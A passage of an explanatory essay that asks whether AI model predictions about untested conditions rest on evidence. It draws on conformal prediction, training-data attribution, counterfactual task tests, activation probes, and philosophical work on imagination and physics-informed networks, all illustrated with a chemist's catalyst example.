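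The guarantee fails if all 19 reactions ran at 60 degrees or below and the new one runs at 90. The new reaction is no longer exchangeable with the others, since someone who saw all 20 could easily tell which one was new. Suppose the model extends a straight line and predicts a yield of 100 per cent. The method would give a range from 92 per cent to the maximum of 100. If the catalyst breaks down and the yield is 55 per cent, the range misses by 37 points. The chemist would get no warning of this from the calculation, because the old errors are the same size whatever the new temperature is.

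A weighted version of the method allows for some distribution shift by giving more weight to past errors from conditions that are more common among the new cases. The chemist has to know how much more common each condition has become, and the rule that links conditions to yields must stay the same. Some past cases must also come from the new conditions. If none ran near 90 degrees, the weighted method gives an infinitely wide range, which is valid but doesn't help the chemist plan an experiment.

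The chemist could instead run at least nine reactions at 90 degrees and start a new list of errors. Eight would be too few for a 90 per cent range, because the formula would then use the ninth error on a list of eight. Once the reactions had been run, the new range would apply to further reactions of the same kind at that temperature.

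## Tracing predictions to training data and internal representations

Tests of accuracy and calibration measure whether a process is reliable, but they can't show whether a prediction derives from relevant evidence, which is the other sense of empirical grounding. To show that, researchers have to find out what the prediction depends on.

### What an influence score estimates

*Training-data attribution* means finding out which training documents a model's output depends on. The most direct method is to retrain the model without some of the data and see what changes, as Xiao and Tadano did with their materials models. Doing this for each document in a language model's training data would take millions of training runs.

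*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. The idea comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use it to estimate how an output would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

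Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, x is the document, L is the *loss* (a measure of how badly the model predicts the document), and f is the output of interest. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L gives the direction in which changing the numbers would raise the loss fastest. Training on the document pushes the numbers the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves, and so how firmly the rest of the data hold the numbers in place. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's push into an actual movement of the numbers.
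- ∇f gives the effect of that movement on the output.

Suppose a model ignores temperature and predicts the same yield for every reaction. Its loss is half the squared error, averaged over the runs. If the yields are 30, 50 and 70 per cent, training sets its one parameter to the average, 50. For the run that yielded 70, ∇L is 50 − 70 = −20. H and ∇f are both 1, so the influence is 20. Removing that run removes a third of the total weight, so the estimated prediction falls by 20/3, to about 43. Retraining without it actually gives 40, the average of 30 and 50. The estimate is off because losing one run in three is a large change, but with a thousand runs the error would be tiny.

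The straight line through the chemist's three yields shows a more serious limit. The line fits every run exactly, so each run has zero ∇L and therefore zero influence. This is correct, because removing any one run leaves the line unchanged. But the prediction of 100 per cent at 90 degrees still depends entirely on those three runs. Similarly, a document can have almost no influence because other documents support the same conclusion.

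For a language model, f is usually based on the probability of a particular answer. If the model has 7 billion adjustable numbers, H would have 49 quintillion entries, far too many to calculate, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

### Documents with answers and documents with procedures

Ruis and colleagues wanted to know whether language models retrieve the answers to reasoning questions or work them out. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the models' pretraining data. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions that involved two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points, or simple equations.

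They then searched each question's 500 most influential documents for its answer. They found the answer for 55 per cent of factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. Some of the missing answers were elsewhere in the sample. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, documents outside the top 500 contained steps of the answer, such as 7 − 4 = 3.

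The influential documents often showed how to solve the problem instead. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap, and neither did control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

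This matters for untested situations because a procedure, unlike a stored answer, works on numbers that nobody has used before. But a procedure isn't evidence about the case. A model that predicts a yield of 100 per cent at 90 degrees may well have learned from documents about slopes how to extend a line. Those documents support the arithmetic, and the chemist's question supplies the measurements, but neither gives a reason to think the yield keeps rising in a straight line. The model would need documents about similar reactions to support that assumption.

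Later work also supports the importance of procedures. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to a model fine-tuned on mathematics and code. Mathematical examples helped most with mathematics, but code examples helped too. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) changed the prompt instead of the training data, giving models either facts, such as definitions and theorems, or procedures, such as solution plans and ways to check a result. Both improved the answers, but procedures generally helped more.

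Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so the most influential documents could be outside that sample. They think the models probably don't retrieve such easy sums from rare documents, but they can't rule it out. They also ignored the data used for fine-tuning.

### Whether influence scores are accurate

The formula's assumptions rarely hold for neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a point of lowest loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Even actually retraining the model gives an unstable answer, because random differences between two training runs can affect the result more than a single document does.

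Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked attribution scores on small language models. They trained models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, and kept the facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present. They then examined the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact. With the best of three attribution methods, only 35 per cent of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 26 per cent. The methods did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars".

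On Wikipedia, most of the other high-scoring sentences mentioned only one of the two names. A sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France is no evidence about France's capital, but it may still have made the model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about capitals. The low figures could therefore mean that the scores are wrong, or that the model learned the fact partly from irrelevant associations.

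Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this ambiguity by fine-tuning a model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. Only those documents could explain a correct answer. When each fact had one supporting document, an attribution method called TRAK found it about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent of them. The rate for EK-FAC, the method Ruis and colleagues used, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

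Part of the cause is the same as in the straight-line example. If a model predicts a word with probability p, the standard loss scales that word's gradient by 1 − p. A word predicted with 99 per cent confidence therefore keeps only a hundredth of its weight, so the words that state a well-learned fact add almost nothing to the score. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes their contribution further with irrelevant words.

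Yu and colleagues removed the factor 1 − p and counted only each document's highest-scoring words. The share of correct documents found then rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They also tested the corrections on an existing set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. Accuracy fell by 40 per cent with the corrections and 8 per cent without them for TRAK, and by 46 and 30 per cent for EK-FAC, so the corrected scores identified documents that mattered more.

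This weakens one of the findings about Cohere's models. Training on documents that contain "7 − 4 = 3" barely changes a model that can already predict it easily, so these documents could rank low even if the model had learned the answer from them. This objection applies less to the high ranking of documents about slopes.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted data. Different methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make. Retraining without the top-ranked documents is the best check, but it usually takes too much computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*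 (2026) mainly uses a less demanding check, training the finished model a little more on those documents and measuring whether the output becomes more likely.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Someone who can't see the training data can still change the question to test whether a model is recalling familiar answers. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine. The method is the same, but nearly all written sums are in base 10, so a model that recalls familiar sums will tend to answer 89 even in base 9.

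Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues used this task and others like it in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). The models they tested, including GPT-4, generally did much worse under the changed rules than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures specific to the familiar version of each task.

Simple changes of base soon stopped being difficult. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a test of number puzzles, whatever the base. Longer calculations are harder, at least for smaller models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave eight open reasoning models problems with numbers of one to ten digits and allowed 32 attempts at each. Every model solved all the base-10 additions.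 Multiplication in base 7 was hardest, with 40 per cent of problems unsolved on average. One model with 7 billion parameters failed on 6 per cent of the three-digit problems and 74 per cent of the four-digit ones.

A model's failure on unfamiliar arithmetic doesn't prove that it has only memorised sums. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) asked small reasoning models questions such as what 6 + 3 is in base 7 (the answer is 12). The models usually calculated the answer without checking it. When the researchers forced the reasoning to begin with a word like "Okay", which tends to set off a more careful style, accuracy rose by up to 60 per cent. So the models could often apply the unfamiliar rule but didn't do so by default.

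Models' reliance on familiar material is still measurable in other tasks. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent when the premises of a problem contradicted what it had memorised. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) kept the rules of chess and varied how familiar the positions were. In the least familiar positions, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting made illegal moves at least 70 per cent of the time. Because of that setting, the result is weak evidence of what the model can do when it reasons at length.

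A model's success can also have more than one explanation. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe, because the winning sets are the rows, columns and diagonals of a magic square. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found that recent models could often adapt to disguised games like this, but couldn't rule out that they had recognised the game and recalled its strategy. Recognising the game wouldn't make their moves any worse. Chemists also predict new reactions by recognising a familiar type, and they go wrong when the resemblance is only superficial.

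Changing a rule also tests only some kinds of reasoning. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that the base-9 sum is an intervention, where the model is given a new rule and works forward from it. A counterfactual, such as whether a catalyst that broke in a hot reactor would have survived in a cool one, also requires the model to infer unobserved conditions from what happened. On problems about code, reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect at interventions but scored less than half on counterfactuals. *Absurd World* (2026) proposes changing a task's symbols, actions and rules separately, which would help show which change causes a failure.

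The chemist can likewise alter the measurements in the question. If the yield at 60 degrees were 60 per cent instead of 70, the best-fitting straight line would give about 84 per cent at 90 degrees instead of 100. If the model's answer falls, its prediction depends on the data, but if the answer stays the same, the model probably isn't using that measurement. In all these tests, however, the question contains the new fact or rule. Carrying at seven when told to shows that a model can use a premise, but not that it could work out, without being told, that a catalyst breaks down above 75 degrees.

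### Reading a model's internal representations

A model might contain relevant knowledge about a catalyst that isn't obvious from its answers. As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates a property of the sentence from these numbers.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used probes in *Is This Just Fantasy?* to test whether models distinguish four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with "yesterday" is inconceivable, because the phrase makes no sense in any world.

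To separate two kinds of sentences, such as probable and impossible, the researchers ran pairs of matching sentences through a model. They subtracted the activations for the impossible sentence from those for the probable one, then averaged the differences over many pairs to get a list of numbers representing a direction. To classify a new pair, they took the inner product of this direction with each sentence's activations and counted the sentence with the higher result as the more probable.

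In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method did as well as or better than comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The original impossible sentences broke laws of physics, but the same directions also helped classify biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with wings. Models learned to identify inconceivable events first and to distinguish improbable events from impossible ones last, a distinction that young children also find hard.

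The researchers then used three of these directions to predict how people would classify each event. The table gives the results for Google's model Gemma-2-9B, showing the predicted and actual percentages of people who said various events were "possible".

| Event | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 99 | 70 | 100 |
| Cleaning a road | 94 | 62 | 97 |
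| Cleaning a cloud | 9 | 57 | 5 |
| Staying awake for 5 hours | 94 | 59 | 100 |
| Staying awake for 5 days | 67 | 63 | 53 |
| Staying awake for 5 years | 25 | 60 | 5 |

The activations contain information about plausibility that the sentence's probability doesn't capture. But the researchers fitted the formula behind these predictions to people's answers about other events, so the percentages don't come from the model alone. Matching people's answers also doesn't make a prediction correct. People have stayed awake for more than five days, yet only 53 per cent of participants said this was possible. A model that matches people closely will share their mistakes, perhaps most often about events that few people know anything about.

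A probe may also find information that the model does not use. The faulty software that always answers 55 has to store the temperature the user types in. Anyone who inspected its memory could read the temperature perfectly, but changing the stored value would not change the answer. Large networks carry much information that does not affect a given output. The Othello networks are a real example. Researchers could read the board almost perfectly from one of them, but another did poorly on the inductive bias probe.

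To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that adding the directions they found to a model's activations can steer the text it writes. This makes it less likely that the directions are irrelevant by-products. But a large artificial change can push a network into a state it never reaches on its own, so successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction when it judges whether something could happen.

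### When the training data are secret

Computing influence scores requires both the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and its training documents. The team that studied Cohere's models had access to both because several members worked at the company. Outsiders can't repeat such a study on a leading commercial model. Many other developers release a model's weights but not its training data. Outsiders can use probes and steering on those models, and can use influence functions on any fine-tuning data they add themselves.

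A chemist with access only to a commercial model's answers has to investigate a prediction by changing the question. This can show that the prediction depends on the yields, the solvent or the catalyst, but not which papers led the model to predict that the yield would keep rising. The developer could investigate that and strengthen the result by retraining a smaller model without those papers. Even if the prediction came from excellent studies of similar reactions, the chemist would still have to judge whether this catalyst behaves like the ones in those studies at 90 degrees.

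## How far human imagination is a good comparison

A chemist judging how a catalyst will behave at 90 degrees may picture the reaction heating up and consider what could go wrong. People judge many unobserved cases this way, such as whether a sofa will fit through a door. They can't inspect how their imagination reaches its answer, just as they can't follow a neural network's calculations. Philosophers who ask whether imagining can justify a belief therefore face much the same problem as those who ask whether an opaque model's prediction can.

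In the past decade or so, several philosophers have argued that imagination can justify empirical beliefs. The traditional view is that it can't, because merely imagining something doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to think it true. Myers reviews the debate in *Imagination as a Source of Empirical Justification*.

### Why imagining might give knowledge

Someone who sees a rock start to roll down a hillside expects it to land in a certain place, and so does someone who only imagines it rolling. Williamson, in *Collective Imagining*, calls the first prediction *online projection* and the second *offline projection*, and argues that both come from the same dispositions. If so, people who are good at predicting where real rocks will land should be fairly good at predicting where imagined ones would. Imagining the rock gives them a conditional belief, such as "if that rock comes loose, it will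 hit the path", which they can remember and pass on to others.

Williamson thinks imagination may well have evolved for this purpose, because it lets people compare actions without trying them all. For example, someone can judge whether they would clear a stream by imagining the jump instead of making it. If imagination evolved because it gives people knowledge, that would explain why it is reliable, even if nobody knows how it works.

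Amy Kind (2016) argues in *Imagining Under Constraints* that people can learn from what they imagine if they constrain it by facts about the world. A *constraint* is a fact or law that limits how an imagined scenario may develop. Under the *reality constraint*, the scenario has to start from how things are, so an imagined sofa must be as wide as the real one. Under the *change constraint*, it has to develop as it would in the world, so the sofa can turn but can't shrink. In *How Imagination Gives Rise To Knowledge*, Kind compares such imagining to a computer simulation, which can give people new information even though it contains only the facts they put into it.

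Myers, in *The Epistemic Status of the Imagination*, adds that an imagining can itself be justified or unjustified, much as a belief can. Suppose a traveller imagines lifting a bag into an overhead compartment. If the traveller imagines the bag at the size they remember, the imagining is justified and can justify the belief that the bag will fit. If wishful thinking leads the traveller to imagine a smaller bag, the imagining can't justify that belief.

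### How well people predict simple physical events

These examples make imagination look reliable, but the philosophers who use them seldom cite tests. Kinberg and Levy point out in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited* that psychologists have tested people on very similar problems since the late 1970s and found systematic errors. A ball that shoots out of a curved tube continues in a straight line, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. Many people, including some who have studied physics, predict that it will keep curving. People also misjudge the path of an object dropped by someone who is moving, and the behaviour of wheels. The errors about wheels matter for Williamson's example, because a rock rolling down a hillside obeys much the same physics.

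In a 1982 study by James Todd and William Warren, people watched two objects collide and judged which was heavier. When both objects had been moving, people usually did well, and in some conditions about 95 per cent of their answers were correct. When one object had been at rest, they tended to overestimate the mass of the moving one, and in some conditions fewer than 30 per cent of their answers were correct, which is worse than random guessing. Because accuracy depended so much on whether both objects had been moving, a single success rate for judging collisions would mean very little.

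A more recent and more charitable explanation of these errors is the *noisy Newtonian* account, on which people predict physical events by roughly applying Newton's laws to uncertain estimates of things like mass and speed. Suppose someone can judge the position of each brick in a tower only to within a centimetre. If the tower would fall in some of the arrangements consistent with what they see and stand in others, the sensible answer is that it might fall. Myers cites a study of this kind to defend imagination's reliability. Kinberg and Levy reply that the study shows people doing as well as they can with uncertain information, and that someone can do this and still be wrong very often.

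The account still matters for untested situations because a person with roughly the right laws and poor measurements should improve with better measurements, even in a new case. The network that predicted orbits had the opposite problem. It predicted positions accurately but had no single law behind its predicted forces. Noise alone doesn't explain people's errors about the curved tube, though, because it should scatter their guesses on both sides of the straight path, and most of the wrong guesses bend the same way.

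Evolution doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Kinberg and Levy note that natural selection favours a trait that beats the available alternatives, all of which may be poor, and that an inaccurate ability can beat an accurate one that uses more resources. If missing a danger is harmful enough, selection can favour an ability that mostly gives false alarms. Imagination may also have evolved mainly to help people deal with one another, in which case there is less reason to expect it to be accurate about physical objects such as rocks. Kinberg and Levy accept that human vision is reliable, but the experimental evidence for that is much stronger than the evidence that imagination is.

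Kind also cites the inventor Nikola Tesla, who wrote that he built and improved machines in his mind and claimed that they invariably worked as he had imagined. Kinberg and Levy quote a later passage in which Tesla admits that his early ideas were almost all "delusive". He attributed these failures to knowing too little about the principles involved, though he had pictured the machines clearly. A report on the papers he left at his death found that his work over the last 15 years was mostly speculative and contained no new, workable methods.

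### Whether the constraints do all the work

That explanation suggests that the principles explain why the successful machines worked. Kinberg and Levy turn this into a dilemma for Kind. If people know their constraints and follow them deliberately, they are doing ordinary hypothetical reasoning: they start from known facts, apply known principles and see what follows. Imagination would then be just a place to do the working, like a blackboard, and nobody calls the answer to a sum done on a blackboard "knowledge via blackboard". If people can't say what their constraints are, the only reason to trust the result is a record of success, and the experiments show that this record is patchy.

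Williamson holds that imagination still contributes something when it is constrained. Big Think's *Essential Imagination* quotes him as saying that people rarely know an explicit formula for a complex situation, so they have to think through the possibilities both imaginatively and realistically. Myers, in *Reasoning with Imagination*, argues that imagining is a form of reasoning in its own right, which combines beliefs, memories and perceptions in a single episode. For example, someone can mentally turn a sofa they saw yesterday without deriving anything from a list of measurements. Kinberg and Levy agree that imagination could work this way, but they want evidence that it gives people knowledge when it does.

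Others question the constraints themselves. Egeland (2024) argues that even constrained imagining can't generate new justification for beliefs about the empirical world. Stuart (2020), in *Productive Anarchy of Scientific Imagination*, objects that the proposed constraints rule out either too much or too little. For example, a rule that objects keep their shape would forbid imagining the sofa's cushions being squashed, while a rule that allowed any amount of squashing would let the imagined sofa fit through any door.

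Someone who wants to know whether a prediction is grounded has little need to decide whether its justification comes from imagination or from the constraints on it. A chemist who imagines a reaction using accurate facts and sound principles has a prediction that rests on evidence either way. But the dilemma does show that someone must either state the constraints and defend them or test how often the predictions are right.

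### Carter's argument for constrained networks

Carter (2024), in *Imagine This*, an unpublished paper, applies the constraints account to neural networks. The argument has five steps:

1. Deep networks are opaque, so Duede accepts their outputs as a source of hypotheses but finds no familiar justification for believing them.
2. Philosophers have traditionally said the same about imagination, which they accept as a source of ideas but not as a reason to believe them.
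3. Imagination can nevertheless justify a belief if people constrain it appropriately, even though its workings stay hidden.
4. Developers can constrain a network with the same sort of knowledge, such as physical laws.
5. The output of an appropriately constrained network can therefore justify a belief, even though the network is opaque.

Carter's main example is the *physics-informed neural network*, which developers train to respect a known law as well as to fit data. Suppose the chemist keeps a reaction at 60 degrees and measures how much of the starting ingredient is left. It is 100 per cent at the start, 50 per cent after 10 minutes and 25 per cent after 20. Many reactions obey this law:

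dC/dt = −kC

C is the amount left, t is the time and k is a constant, here about 0.069 per minute. The law means that the ingredient disappears at a rate proportional to the amount left. The network takes a time t and gives a predicted amount N(t). An ordinary network only has to match the measurements, but training a physics-informed one minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = average of (N(tᵢ) − Cᵢ)² + w × average of (N′(sⱼ) + kN(sⱼ))²

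The first term compares the predictions with the amounts Cᵢ that the chemist measured at times tᵢ. The second term is the penalty, weighted by w. N′ is the slope of the network's curve, so N′ + kN is zero wherever the curve obeys the law. The penalty requires no measurements, so the times sⱼ can run up to an hour, beyond the last measurement at 20 minutes.

Suppose the network's curve levels off at 25 per cent after 20 minutes. This fits all three measurements perfectly, so an ordinary network's loss does not penalise it. But the slope there is 0, while under the law the amount should fall by 0.069 × 25, or about 1.7 percentage points per minute. The squared error in the penalty is therefore about 3.0 at every later time. Training lowers the curve towards the value given by the law, about 1.6 per cent after an hour.

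This penalty is a *soft constraint*, because the network's predictions can deviate slightly from the law if that improves the fit to the data. A *hard constraint* allows no exceptions. For example, if the chemist defines the prediction as 100 + t × N(t), it must equal 100 at the start, whatever the network has learned.

If the catalyst stops working after 30 minutes, the remaining 12.5 per cent of the ingredient never reacts. The network still predicts that about 1.6 per cent will be left after an hour, because the penalty steers it away from the true curve, which breaks the law. Carter's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the word "appropriately", which has to include the condition that the law holds in the new case. The chemist doesn't know whether it will at 90 degrees.

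The dilemma about imagination also arises for these networks, although neither Carter nor Kinberg and Levy apply it to them. In this example, the law and the starting amount determine the whole curve, so the chemist could calculate the 1.6 per cent without the network, and the law alone would justify the answer. Physics-informed networks are more useful when an equation is hard to solve, or when developers know only part of the physics and training has to estimate the rest, such as the value of k. In the second case, the known law supports part of the prediction. The rest depends on what an opaque network has learned from data, so the user needs separate evidence that this part is reliable.

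Carter also argues that constraints make a network less opaque, because users know what guided its training and can access its weights. But knowing the penalty doesn't reveal which function the network has learned. The passage Carter quotes about weights that users can choose also seems to refer to numbers like w, which balance the terms of the loss, not to the many numbers inside the network.

Kieval reaches a more cautious conclusion. Scientists normally learn from a model by giving each part a meaning, as when one term in an equation stands for the force of gravity, but they can't do this for the individual numbers in a deep network. Kieval argues that developers can partly make up for this by designing the network around what they know of the problem, which makes it more likely to learn something that generalises. AlphaFold 2's design, for example, reflects the rule that if two amino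 acids in a protein are 4 units apart and the second is 5 units from a third, the first and third can be at most 9 units apart. The justification such a design provides is provisional and local, and Kieval doesn't claim that the design makes the network transparent.

*Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence* (Gan, 2025) describes a program that is closer still to Kind's account and recognises chairs without a neural network. It builds a three-dimensional model of an object from pictures and simulates dropping it at various angles to find out which way up it can stand. It then simulates dropping a person onto the object and checks whether the person ends up sitting. After training on 30 examples, the program classified 97 per cent of 300 test images correctly, compared with 83 per cent for a neural network trained on nearly 10,000 examples.

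Gan points out that such simulations, like Kind's imaginings, are informative only if they represent the object and the laws of physics accurately. On Kinberg and Levy's view, the physics is what makes the result informative. That is no drawback for users, who can replay the simulation to see why the program rejected a stool. But the programmers had to specify what a chair is, and it is hard to see how the method could be used to recognise speech or summarise a text.

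### Where the constraints come from

A general language model has no penalty for breaking physical laws, and no physics simulator unless someone gives it one as a tool. Carter's argument therefore doesn't directly apply to it. The model could still resemble human imagination in other ways, so the comparison needs testing at several points. Carter and the philosophers of imagination don't raise most of the differences below as objections.

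Human imagination and AI models' predictions differ in who sets the constraints, and when. In *Core Imagination*, Boardman and Schoonen (2025) argue that people inherit some constraints from basic systems for tracking objects, which already operate in infancy. In one experiment, infants of six and eight months watched a toy car roll down a ramp and pass behind a screen. They were surprised when the car came out the other side if a solid block had been in its path. Boardman and Schoonen think imagination reuses these systems, so people imagine solid objects as solid without deciding to.

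Boardman and Schoonen consider it important that nobody chooses these constraints. Someone who decides to imagine only people who can't walk through walls, and then concludes that people can't walk through walls, has learned nothing. They compare this to trying to get richer by handing yourself a dollar. They are concerned with knowledge of what is possible, but the same objection could be raised against physics-informed networks, because developers choose the law. The best reply is that the answer of 1.6 per cent still has to be worked out from the equation the developers chose, and working out what follows from an equation can be very informative.

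A more serious problem is that developers build in a constraint before they know every question a user will ask, so a law that works at 60 degrees may shape an answer about 90 degrees. A chemist who is picturing the reaction can remember halfway through that catalysts sometimes break down, and drop the assumption that this one will survive. A physics-informed network can't drop an assumption this way after training, but a language model that reasons in writing can. The language model's constraints are also more like a person's because they came from a kind of experience, training, and nobody can list them all. But because nobody can list them all, Kinberg and Levy's dilemma implies that the user has to rely on the model's record.

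### What selection rewards

Williamson's argument from evolution is also hard to extend to language models. People who badly misjudged streams and falling rocks would have tended to leave fewer descendants. Pretraining instead adjusts a model to predict what people write, including their widespread mistakes. If most texts said that a ball leaving a curved tube keeps curving, pretraining would reward the model for predicting that.

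This contrast is weaker than it looks, because selection for survival isn't selection for accuracy either, as Kinberg and Levy's objections show. Some AI training also rewards accuracy more directly than evolution did. For example, weather models train on reconstructions of past weather, and Mule and colleagues fine-tuned language models on which of two research ideas had scored higher.

But training on outcomes mainly improves predictions for the kinds of case it includes. For example, FourCastNet badly underestimated strong tropical storms when its training data contained none. Human imagination has a similar limit, since evolution never selected people for predicting how a catalyst behaves at 90 degrees.

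### Correction by perception and action

Someone who wrongly imagines that a sofa will fit through a door finds out when they try to carry it through. Rucińska and Gallagher (2021) argue in *Making imagination even more embodied* that the processes people use to move their bodies also constrain what they imagine. If so, a person who has carried furniture may imagine the sofa's path more realistically than one who hasn't. A model trained only on text has learned from many descriptions of moving house, but it has never tried to move a sofa and found that it didn't fit.

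An obvious reply is to train models on images. Buckner argues in *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination* that neural networks can now do much of what David Hume assigned to the imagination. A *generative adversarial network* turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Changing the numbers in the right direction can rotate the pictured object, even to angles absent from the training images. Other networks can combine familiar features into things that don't exist, such as winged horses. DeepMind's Imagination-Augmented Agents, from 2017, go further by simulating the results of possible actions before choosing one.

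*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a 2024 conference commentary on Buckner's book, objects that picturing something is different from knowing what it leads to. Someone who has always heard a bell before meals expects food when it rings, but being able to draw a bell doesn't teach a network to expect anything. Likewise, a convincing picture of the sofa halfway through the door doesn't show that it would fit.

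The commentary also cites tests of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and forms part of several image generators. CLIP was right more than 92 per cent of the time about captions like "red cube". Its accuracy was 31 per cent for new captions that described two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, and zero for new captions in which the order mattered, such as "cube behind cylinder". In another test, people judged that only 22 per cent of the images generated by DALL-E 2 showed the relation in the prompt.

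Much better image models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date, but the objection about picturing and predicting doesn't depend on them. The objection is weaker for systems like DeepMind's agents, which simulate what comes next, and for the weather models, whose predictions are checked against the actual next state of the atmosphere throughout training.

However, more experience doesn't always correct errors. People have watched wheels all their lives and still misjudge how they move. And neither a person nor a model can get feedback on a prediction before the event happens.

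### Telling invention from recall

People usually know whether they are imagining a sofa in a doorway or remembering one, although they sometimes confuse the two. A language model uses the same process to repeat a published yield as to invent one, generating one token at a time, and the two figures can look equally authoritative.

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested how models answer questions about invented concepts. One model made up a concept, wrote a multiple-choice question about it and marked one of the four options as correct, and another model then answered the question. For example, one question asked which celestial event would herald the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". This faith doesn't exist, so the answering model couldn't have known the answer. Across thirteen models, the answers matched the marked option 54 per cent of the time, compared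 with 25 per cent for guessing. The figure rose to 86 per cent when the first model wrote a paragraph about its concept before writing the question, even though the answering model never received the paragraph.

Three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models. The marked option was often the longest, but neither picking the longest option nor picking the one with the most probable wording was enough to explain the models' scores. Most models from before ChatGPT scored close to chance. Two newer small models did well even without post-training, so Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shared answers come from pretraining data.

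They also added a fifth option, which stated that the concept doesn't exist. Models often recognised the paragraphs as fictional when asked directly, but they failed to use this when answering questions based on them, and chose the fifth option much less often. However, users can ask directly whether something is fictional. They can also ask for the source of any yield that a model presents as published, and look it up. All thirteen models are now old, and current ones may do better.

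Agreement about the Zorban faith can't be evidence of truth, because there are no facts about it. It is an extreme version of the shared errors in the models' rankings of laboratory experiments. Kinberg and Levy do give imagination the role of listing possibilities for evidence to rule out, and the agreement matters there too, because that role requires variety more than accuracy. Williamson expects groups to imagine better than individuals partly because their members have different experience. Five models that invent similar things may therefore give the chemist fewer distinct ways the reaction could fail at 90 degrees than five chemists with different backgrounds would.

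If models invent facts and imagine scenarios by the same process, we might expect more imaginative models to hallucinate more. Tang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), using Whiteboard, a benchmark that scores both in the same answer. It counts novel content that the prompt allows as imagination, and content that the prompt doesn't support as hallucination. They gave 79 models the same 80 prompts and compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination, using three versions of the scores. Of the 189 correlations, 23 passed all their statistical checks, and 22 of those were negative. For example, models that were better at developing a counterfactual scenario made fewer errors of logic and physics (a correlation of −0.61).

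Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination reduces hallucination, but part of this result comes from how answers were scored. A counterfactual gets a high imagination score only if it respects cause and effect, and breaking cause and effect counts as a logical error. An answer that breaks cause and effect is therefore likely to score lower on imagination and higher on hallucination. When people rated the same answers, the overall correlation between imagination and hallucination was −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the automatic scores. The study is reasonable evidence that imaginative models don't hallucinate more, but weaker evidence that imagination reduces hallucination.

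Whiteboard also checks whether an answer stays within what its prompt supports, not whether a prediction would come true. A scenario about the reaction at 90 degrees could be consistent with every cause and effect in the prompt and still be wrong, because the prompt didn't mention that the catalyst breaks down.

### Whether anyone has mapped the errors

Psychologists have spent decades finding out where people's physical predictions go wrong. As a result, someone judging a collision can know to be suspicious of their intuition if one of the objects was at rest. These findings are far from complete, and Kinberg and Levy note that nobody has yet identified the range of situations in which human imagination is trustworthy.

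Maps of models' errors go out of date quickly because developers keep replacing the models. In Lippert and colleagues' test, GPT-4 forecast far better than GPT-3.5, so a map of GPT-3.5's errors would have been a poor guide to GPT-4's. But models are much easier to test than people. A researcher can put ten thousand questions to one version of a model and repeat each with a single detail changed, and the model won't get tired or remember its earlier answers. In principle, this could produce a more detailed map than psychologists have for any person.

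Either kind of map can cover only cases with known outcomes, so a chemist who asks a colleague or a model what will happen at 90 degrees still has to judge whether those cases are similar enough to the untested one.

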